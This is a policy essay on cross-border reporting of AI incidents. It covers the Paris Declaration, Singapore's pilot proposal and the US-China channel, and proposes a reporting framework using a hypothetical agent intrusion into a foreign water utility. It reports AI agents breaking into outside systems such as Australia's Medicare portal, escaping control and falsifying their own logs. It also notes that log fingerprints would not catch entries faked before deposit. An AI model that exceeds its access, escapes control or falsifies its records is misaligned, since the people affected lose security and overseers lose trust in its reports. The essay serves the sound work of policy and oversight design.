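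The counts also depend on how open companies are. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a scheme for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" conduct by its models, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). In a count based on news, a company that publishes six reports looks worse than one that publishes none. The six may also be a small share of the total, if California is right that OpenAI had not publicly reported most of the cases in which it lost control of agents.

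Different organisations also arrive at very different totals. Stanford HAI counted 362 in 2025. CLTR, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August 2026, including 306 in July, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary reposted by a Chinese business site. The two organisations evidently count different things. Even within one organisation's count, a rise could mean that AI is failing more often, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested.

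Officials can still use press counts to spot a type of fraud that has appeared in several countries, and nobody needs a developer's permission to compile them. To learn about events inside laboratories, governments would have to get reports from the companies, or from other governments that already have them.

### The Paris Declaration

At a meeting President Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026, governments and developers promised to share more of this information. The French presidency published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published the same text, with a list of signatories, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

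The Dutch list has nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new endorsements, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and this may explain some of the difference.

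The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. xAI and the Chinese developers are not on either list. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did join the discussions. Within a week, the United States had signed a different declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore. That declaration covers protecting AI supply chains and preventing the theft and smuggling of technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

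OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore sign commitments to share information without the US government making any commitment itself. If the government objected to a particular disclosure, those commitments would give the companies little protection.

The Paris text is worded more strongly on some subjects than on others. Developers "commit" to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold test results and testing tools.

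The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" for incidents. On the details, however, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements to align how they classify incidents and to share timely information about serious ones. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. The text contains no classification, deadline or reporting form, and names no office to receive the warnings.

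The range of information is wide, however, covering serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", whether the warning comes from a company or a government. An escape in which nobody was hurt could count as such a signal. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's legal threshold for reporting, but OpenAI could hardly argue that it was outside this description.

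Critics doubt that the signatories will follow through. The French safety organisation CeSIA said that the declaration has no means of enforcement, Stanciuc reports, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Canadian law professor who brought up Tumbler Ridge, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents, but that such promises fail without regulators and people to follow up. A developer that did not report an escape would break its promise but face no penalty under the declaration, and without an inspector, the other signatories might never find out.

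Voluntary promises can be a reasonable first step. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and it would normally bind governments rather than the companies that hold the logs. In Paris, governments and companies signed the same document less than four months after the Hugging Face breach became public. Voluntary practice can also become law later. Developers promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers the following year. Legislators had an easier task because they could point to existing documents instead of asking for something new.

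This argument depends on somebody trying the system out. If OpenAI warns the Dutch government about an incident in 2027, for example, officials will learn whether the warning reached the right person and contained enough detail to act on. As of early December, no government or company had publicly described a warning passed on under the declaration. Publishing the first evaluation findings in the promised format would be an easier test, because nobody would have to admit to an incident.

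### Singapore's proposal for a pilot

Twelve days earlier, on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had suggested a more practical first step at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. Twenty-two countries and the European Commission took part. The meeting followed up the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a September declaration whose signatories had asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

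Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments everywhere use the models and notice failures too. Many of these failures harm nobody, and no existing rule requires anyone to report them. He compared them to near misses in aviation, which investigators study so that the same problem does not cause a crash later.

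Under Wong's proposal, interested countries would first agree on incident categories and the information to record. They would then work out how to collect and exchange reports securely. After a trial period, they would know the practical difficulties and could decide whether to build something larger. Participation would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

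Such a pilot would suit affected states because they could supply much of the information themselves. Suppose Country D reported that discharge letters written with one version of Larkfield's model had left out a drug. If two other countries had similar reports about the same version used with different hospital software, officials would have good reason to suspect the model. They could warn other hospitals before Larkfield answered any questions.

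Such a pilot would reveal little about internal use, because users cannot report on a model they have never seen. Its first results would also be hard to interpret. A country with a good reporting system would appear to have more failures than a country with a bad one, and some governments might not want to embarrass a supplier they depend on. Five or six countries might produce only a handful of matching cases in the first year, but that would be enough to find out whether the categories made sense and whether hospitals could fill in the form.

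Norway and Finland said after the meeting that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They gave no timetable and did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted Wong's pilot, EconoTimes reports. By early December, there was no public sign that the pilot had begun.

### The channel between the United States and China

Neither the Paris Declaration nor Singapore's proposal includes the United States or China, which build nearly all frontier models. In September 2026, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

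Bessent said in November that either government would be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. But public statements do not specify who would staff the channel for these alerts, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu's commentary says the threshold is disputed because China does not want the United States alone to decide what counts as a serious threat. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. VOA cites a Reuters report in which people briefed on the preparations said senior officials had mostly been contacting each other directly.

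Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to always involve people in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account included a general promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

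The dialogue was also supposed to resume in November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th. It is not publicly clear whether the session took place, and neither government is known to have sent the other an incident report through the new channel.

Lee and Hedlin argue in Delo that the US and Chinese governments have a more urgent problem than the channel between them. Leading AI companies in both countries do not reliably give their own governments the information that the channel is supposed to carry. The United States has no federal reporting requirement, and several agencies share oversight in China.

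If the agent in the Medicare break-in had entered a Chinese government portal on 19 June instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American servers within days and asked Washington whether it was an attack. OpenAI did not document the incident until August, so American officials could have denied ordering an attack but could not have explained what had happened. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considers a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He warns that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

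A working channel between governments would have some value even before companies report more. A government could ask a developer to investigate as soon as the other government raised an alarm, which might reveal an incident weeks earlier. Governments could also share their own mistakes, which they know about without company reports. Huxiu describes a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026 because an analyst's AI chatbot had wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. A senior analyst noticed the error and the operation was called off. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is accurate, the US government already had the information it needed to warn China about the error. It might not have wanted to, because the warning would have revealed how its intelligence analysts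 worked.

Trust is also a difficulty, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to pass it off as an accident. The recipient would want to see logs before believing the explanation. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. Testing methods would qualify, and Bessent has said he expects the two countries to exchange them.

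Lee and Hedlin want the United States and China to fix their domestic arrangements first. They propose that the United States make its testing policy binding and set rules for outside audits, with a government agency or an industry association choosing and paying the auditors. They would have China's internet regulator define what companies must report, while technical bodies develop the tests.

Other countries would benefit from these changes only if the two governments shared what they learned more widely, and nothing published about the channel provides for that. If an American developer's AI agent broke into systems in China and Australia on the same night, the US government might call the Chinese government while the Australian government waited for an email from the company.

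## Designing a link between national monitoring and foreign data

Australia would not have had to wait for OpenAI's email if an American authority had collected a report on the break-in and passed it on. Securities regulators, air accident investigators and health ministries have exchanged information this way for decades, with mixed results. AI officials could borrow many of their rules.

Suppose one of Larkfield's agents, during an internal training run in Country A, gets into a server at a water utility in Country D. It copies a maintenance schedule and two staff passwords, then returns to its task. The water keeps running and the utility notices nothing. Before anyone in Country D can change the passwords, Larkfield has to detect the intrusion and report it to an authority in Country A. The authority has to recognise that the event matters abroad and have legal permission to send the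 report to Country D, where someone has to read it. Other developers and utilities should then learn from what happened.

### Detecting and reporting the event

A reporting duty has no effect until someone at Larkfield notices the intrusion. The company therefore has to record what its agents do on outside systems, keep the records for a set time and set up alarms that alert a person. GovAI also recommends making it easier to trace an agent to its developer. For example, if each agent's traffic carried an identifier, the utility could match a line in its own log with one in Larkfield's.

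Searching for incidents after they happen is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors to search around 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its agents. By early October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents.

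International aviation rules require large aircraft to carry flight recorders, so investigators know before any crash what evidence should exist. Developers have no such standard for AI agents. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can tamper with its own records, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. A recorder for AI agents would therefore have to run on a system that the agents cannot alter.

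A 72-hour deadline should start when a company becomes aware of an event, which in Larkfield's case is Wednesday morning, when its staff see an alarm. Under New York's law, the deadline will start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company can delay it by continuing to investigate. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts.

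The first notice can be short. It should give the time, the outside system, the model, whether the activity is continuing and whom to call. A fuller account could follow within 30 days, the usual deadline for a preliminary report on an air accident. Requiring the first notice within hours would take engineers away from stopping the agent and produce more mistaken reports. Governments may still want notice that quickly. *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026) reports that in October, at a closed meeting in Singapore, several countries pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI-driven attacks faster.

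Nobody in Country D was hurt, so Larkfield would report the intrusion only if the law covered near misses. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, offers a model. It covers accidents and "serious incidents", in which an accident was highly probable. Since people can disagree about probability, the annex lists examples, such as a narrowly avoided collision. A similar list for AI could include an agent entering an outside system without permission, obtaining passwords or falsifying its logs, and someone copying a model's weights out of the company.

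Larkfield may also fear that its report will be used against it. American pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential scheme that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The scheme also removes names before sharing lessons, but this would protect AI companies less, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one made a report. Australia has accepted a recommendation to explore protection for companies that report, but Piper Alderman points out that the government's November plan for a new AI law does not mention any.

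### Deciding who needs to know

The authority in Country A receives Larkfield's notice on Friday, probably along with many others. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of parliament that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. If the authority forwarded every notice, officials abroad might miss the ones that concerned them.

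The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, have a simple test for deciding what to pass on. Health officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event by asking four questions:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

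If the answer to at least two questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. Some diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

An AI authority could ask whether the harm was serious, whether the behaviour was unexpected, and whether it could recur in other countries. Larkfield's agent did little damage, but its behaviour was unexpected and another run could repeat it. Unauthorised access to a computer in another country could require notification in every case, as smallpox does. Country A and Country D would have to agree on these definitions in advance. Otherwise, Country A might record the event as a software fault when Country D would have called it a break-in.

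Countries have sometimes failed to follow the health rules, which contain no penalties. The WHO learned of the pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a city website and other public sources, not from a formal notification by China. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the rules required a first reply within 24 hours. Countries that do report may suffer for it. South Africa promptly announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days Britain and many other countries had restricted travel from the region.

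Country A could likewise expect other governments to suspend Larkfield's products if it reported the intrusion. Governments receiving the report could promise not to suspend products on the basis of a first notice alone. But the health rules already discouraged unjustified travel restrictions, and governments still imposed them on South Africa.

An AI escape is also easier to conceal than an outbreak. Doctors abroad can identify a virus once it infects people there, but an AI's escape from a training run may leave no traces that outsiders recognise. AI has no equivalent of the WHO to receive reports and question governments. Two countries could still apply the 24-hour rule to their replies to each other. If the water utility found the intruder first, Country D could expect at least an acknowledgement from Country A within a day.

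The authority in Country A may hesitate to embarrass a company that its government wants to support. A default rule would help by requiring officials to send the first notice to Country D if they have not finished their assessment within 48 hours.

### Permission to pass the report on

A legal gateway is a provision that permits an authority to pass information to another body, including a foreign one. Without one, an official who shares information may be breaking the law. In the United States, for example, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. Country A's law on AI incidents should therefore name the kinds of foreign agency that may receive reports and what they may use them for.

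Securities regulators have the most useful precedent. In 2002, their international organisation, IOSCO, adopted a multilateral memorandum, which more than 120 authorities have since signed. If a regulator in Brazil suspects someone of trading on inside information through a broker in Singapore, it can ask the Singaporean regulator to use its own powers to obtain the broker's records or question a witness. The Singaporean regulator cannot refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in Singapore. Unlike mutual legal assistance, the memorandum does not require a criminal case.

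Before an authority can sign IOSCO's cooperation agreement, officials from other countries check whether its laws let it collect the required information and send it abroad. Many governments changed their laws so that their regulators could pass this check, and IOSCO later published the names of members that had not signed. Requests under the agreement grew from a few dozen in 2003 to thousands a year by the mid-2010s. A newer version, adopted in 2016, adds powers such as obtaining audit papers and freezing assets.

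The memorandum is not legally binding, and a regulator may refuse a request that conflicts with its domestic law or its country's essential interests. China's securities regulator signed it in 2007, but American officials could not get the audit files they needed until Congress threatened Chinese companies' listings on American stock exchanges.

An AI version of the securities memorandum would work well for Country D once it had received the first notice of an intrusion. If its investigators asked for the agent's full log, the authority in Country A could order Larkfield to produce it and then send them a copy. But the securities memorandum mostly works by request, and Country D cannot ask about an intrusion it does not know about. Signatories need only make reasonable efforts to volunteer information that might help another regulator, so the AI agreement would have to make the first notice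 compulsory.

It would also have to limit what Country D could do with the information. Under the securities memorandum, a regulator may use what it receives for the purpose stated in its request and for closely related enforcement. It needs the sender's consent for any other use. If a court demands the documents or someone files a freedom-of-information request for them, the regulator must tell the sender and claim any exemption its law allows.

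Country D could accept similar limits on how it uses the first notice. It could use the notice to secure computers, warn other utilities and ask questions, but not to fine Larkfield or help a local competitor. If it later wanted to impose a penalty, it would make a separate request or rely on its own evidence. The limits should not stop it from notifying the people whose data the agent took.

### Acting on the report

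The notice reaches Country D on Sunday, so somebody has to be on duty to read it. The health regulations require each country to have a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for almost 36 hours. A contact point also needs to know whom to call next. According to Information Age, OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites, so one message to one agency was not enough.

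The duty officer in Country D phones the utility, whose staff change the passwords and save their logs. Annex 13 has useful rules for how several countries can share the investigation that follows. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the country of the airline, may each appoint a representative. These representatives can see all relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and receive copies of documents. The investigation's sole aim is to prevent future accidents, so courts and regulators have to deal with blame separately.

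This system has worked in thousands of investigations, including some that could embarrass a powerful manufacturer. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopia led the inquiry and American investigators took part. When the two sides disagreed about the final report, the Americans published their comments, so readers could compare the two accounts.

The system works less well when the country leading the investigation is under suspicion. In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. Iran led the investigation under the annex, and about six months passed before specialists in Paris read the aircraft's recorders. Canada and Ukraine, which had lost many citizens and residents, rejected the final report as inadequate.

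The location of the evidence also makes AI incidents harder to investigate. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage in the country that leads the investigation. Larkfield's intrusion left only a few lines in the utility's log in Country D, and the training records are in Country A, so Country D would have little to examine if it led. It would probably do better to let Country A lead and to send a representative with access to the logs, the right to have questions put to Larkfield's engineers, and the right to publish a dissent. With Country A's consent, the representative could work there without breaking the rule in the *Lotus* judgment.

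Annex 13 gives fewer rights to a country whose only connection with a crash is that its citizens died. That country may send an expert to visit the scene and receive factual information that the investigators have approved for release. An AI agreement should grant more, because many affected states would otherwise have only these rights. If one faulty model affected 60 countries, though, Larkfield could hardly admit 60 representatives, so the countries could choose three or four people to act for all of them.

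### Returning the lessons

Country D's engineers find that the agent entered through an old remote-access program. Larkfield needs to know this because its own log may record what the agent typed but not why that worked. Other water utilities need to know which program to remove, and other developers should test whether their agents would do the same.

GovAI proposes that developers make plans to fix such failures, that authorities check whether developers have carried out those plans, and that the lessons be shared with the whole industry. The EU's reporting rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely. In aviation, a country that receives a safety recommendation from another country's investigators must say within 90 days what it has done or why it has done nothing. Under the same rule for AI, officials in Country D could expect a reply within 90 days and would have grounds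 to complain if they did not get one.

Aviation has a worse record of publishing accident reports than its reputation suggests. Under Annex 13, investigators should publish a final report within a year if possible, but the airline association IATA complained in 2023 that they had published reports on fewer than half of the accidents of the previous five years. AI developers need answers even sooner. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so a late report still helps its pilots, but Larkfield may replace its model twice within a year. For AI, investigators could publish provisional lessons after 30 days and correct them later.

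### What countries without developers can offer

Almost every securities regulator supervises some local brokers and traders, so each can expect to make and receive requests. The AI link would be one-sided, because Country A would send most of the notices about internal models and Country D would have none to send back. The American government might reasonably ask what it would gain.

Countries without frontier developers can supply evidence about models in use. Their hospitals, banks and utilities run American and Chinese models in many languages and will find faults that the developers missed. Their server logs can also show what an escaped agent did after it left the developer's network. Lawrence Wong made part of this argument when he proposed Singapore's AI incident reporting pilot. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* quotes him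 as preferring small groups of interested countries to an "elaborate new international architecture".

The securities memorandum admits authorities based on their laws, regardless of market size. An AI agreement could similarly require secure storage, a confidentiality law and a contact point staffed day and night. But many poorer countries would need money and training to meet these conditions. Most countries missed the health regulations' 2012 deadline for building adequate systems to detect and respond to outbreaks. Neighbouring countries could share a centre for receiving reports and jointly employ its engineers.

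A country should not have to meet any conditions before being told that someone has broken into its computers. The link could reserve detailed logs and other countries' reports for members while sending every victim a basic warning. The September declaration that led to Wong's proposal asks governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Its signatories include Kenya and South Africa but not the United States or China, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

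*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stronger incentive. An international agency would monitor national AI regimes, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes, and only countries whose regimes met its standards could import the most advanced chips. This could persuade a country that wanted to build data centres, but it would have much less influence on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips and whose reports other countries need most. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

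Burnham wants to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, LBC reports. He hopes members will agree that developers should report incidents quickly. The United States and China belong to the G20, so the issue would at least reach the governments whose cooperation matters most.

### Trade secrets, security flaws and national security

Developers have good reason to worry about foreign officials reading their logs. The logs could show how a company trains its agents, and a government might pass this information to a domestic competitor. A first notice need not include it, because the utility can change its passwords without knowing how Larkfield trains its agents. If investigators needed the full logs, they could read them at the authority's office in Country A and take away only their notes. Some secrets would still be at risk, because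 Larkfield might have to describe how a safeguard worked to explain why it failed, and visiting experts would remember what they had read.

A warning about a security flaw could also help attackers if it leaked before the owner repaired the flaw. Sending it to 30 governments would create 30 places where it could leak. Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. While the law was being drafted, security experts objected that a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would attract spies. The final text lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries for security reasons.

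Country A could go further and send the details only to the utility and Country D's cyber agency. Other countries would learn that agents were exploiting a certain type of remote-access program, and would receive the technical details once a fix was available. If the intrusion depended on bypassing Larkfield's safeguards, the authority should withhold the method until Larkfield had blocked it.

National security is the hardest objection to answer because a government may be right to keep an incident secret. Larkfield's agent might have been working for Country A's army, or the notice might reveal that Country A's spies were watching the same server. The securities memorandum allows refusals on grounds of national interest, and the Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft. Governments would almost certainly demand a similar exception for AI.

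The exception can still allow some warnings. In March 2024, despite very bad relations, the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a concert in Moscow, and it did not have to reveal how it knew. Russia's president dismissed the public warnings as blackmail, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. Country A could likewise tell Country D to change two passwords without explaining the source of its advice. Country D could then protect the server but would learn nothing about the model. A yearly count of withheld reports, checked by a parliamentary committee with security clearance, might discourage Country A from using the exception to save Larkfield embarrassment.

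### Checking a partner that nobody trusts

Suppose Country A reports no incidents for a year and officials in Country D suspect it is hiding some. They can search their own servers for traces of escaped agents and compare findings with other countries. If three countries found the same agent and Country A had reported none of the cases, they would know its reporting was incomplete. They could not learn about escapes that left no trace or reached only systems in Country A.

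*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how rival governments such as the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower protection promising because these have worked in other fields and can apply to many kinds of claim. An engineer who saw the alarm at Larkfield would be the most direct check on a missing report. But an engineer in an authoritarian country might risk prison by speaking, and those who did speak might know about only one team.

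Most of the technical methods involve chips. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that nobody moved them. This would be possible now if the host country admitted the inspectors. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it signals and timing its replies, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the replies, so the chips would need better protection against tampering.

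A data centre could keep a register of every job its chips ran. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. They would then add up the chip time that the register did not explain. If the total was too small for a large training run, they could conclude that the data centre had not secretly carried one out.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry enough data to answer users' text questions but too little for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology. They estimate that developers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years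 and then fit it to existing chips.

These methods would help Country D find an undeclared training run. But even if a register listed Larkfield's run accurately and the run used the expected amount of chip time, Country D could not tell from those records that the agent had entered the water utility's server during the run. An agreement on incidents therefore needs evidence about agents' actions as well as about chips.

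If Country A claimed that Larkfield had corrected the agent's behaviour, Country D could check by running its own test in a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This would keep the model's weights hidden from Country D and the test questions hidden from Larkfield. Both sides could also confirm that the tested model was the one Larkfield was using. But the current protection may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and a good result would show only that the agent passed this test.

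Log fingerprints could provide another check. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Larkfield could deposit one with an independent body every hour without revealing the log. If investigators later obtained the log, they could tell whether anyone had edited it after the deposit. They could not tell whether it was accurate to begin with, so an agent that had falsified its entries before the deposit would pass the check.

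The vast majority of the methods that Scher and Thiergart examine need years of further research. Developers may also learn to spread training across many small data centres, which inspectors would struggle to find. Rerunning jobs to check them requires a computer that both sides trust, and neither government would want the other to supply it. The proposals also assume strong political support and some cooperation from the country under inspection. A country such as Australia would be unlikely to get permission to inspect American data centres on its own. It would have to rely on inspections that the United States had accepted for another reason, such as an agreement with China.

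### The Medicare break-in with a 72-hour deadline

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after its agent entered the Medicare portal. The company is known to have discovered the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after the entry, but it did not send the email for another 29 days. The Straits Times uses the American date of entry, 18 June, which makes the first period 55 days and the total 84.

The table shows, in Australian dates, how different rules would have changed the result. The third row assumes an American authority had 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 to forward it.

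| Rule | Days before discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 29 | 83 |
| OpenAI tells Australia within 72 hours | 54 | 3 | 57 |
| OpenAI tells an American authority within 72 hours, which then tells Australia | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| OpenAI tells Australia at once | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| OpenAI discovers the break-in after a week and tells Australia within 72 hours | 7 | 3 | 10 |

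With a 72-hour deadline, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, five days after the email. At the same speed, it would have confirmed the flaw by 20 August. The agent had needed no account or password, so an attacker who found the same flaw could have used it during those weeks.

The result depends on how the law is worded. A duty limited to released models, or to incidents that injure people, would not have covered the break-in. If the reporting deadline had run only from when OpenAI determined that an incident had occurred, the company could have argued that it was still establishing the facts. OpenAI may also have known about the break-in before 12 August, since its security team had recorded it by that date at the latest. In that case, a deadline that ran from awareness would have required notice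 even earlier.

Because 15 August was a Saturday, an email to the public tip-off address might have waited until Monday or later, which would have used up part of the time gained. A deadline for the company also would not have made Australian officials pass the message on any faster.

No rule on sharing would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the Medicare break-in and so could not have reported it. After 27 of those days, Hugging Face disclosed the attack that prompted OpenAI to search its old runs. If OpenAI had been required to watch later runs more closely after a warning, such as the irregular activity it noticed in May, it might have discovered the break-in within days.

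Australia might also have detected the intruder itself. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, so an alarm for repeated refusals followed by a new file on the server might have alerted someone that morning. No such alert is on record, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.
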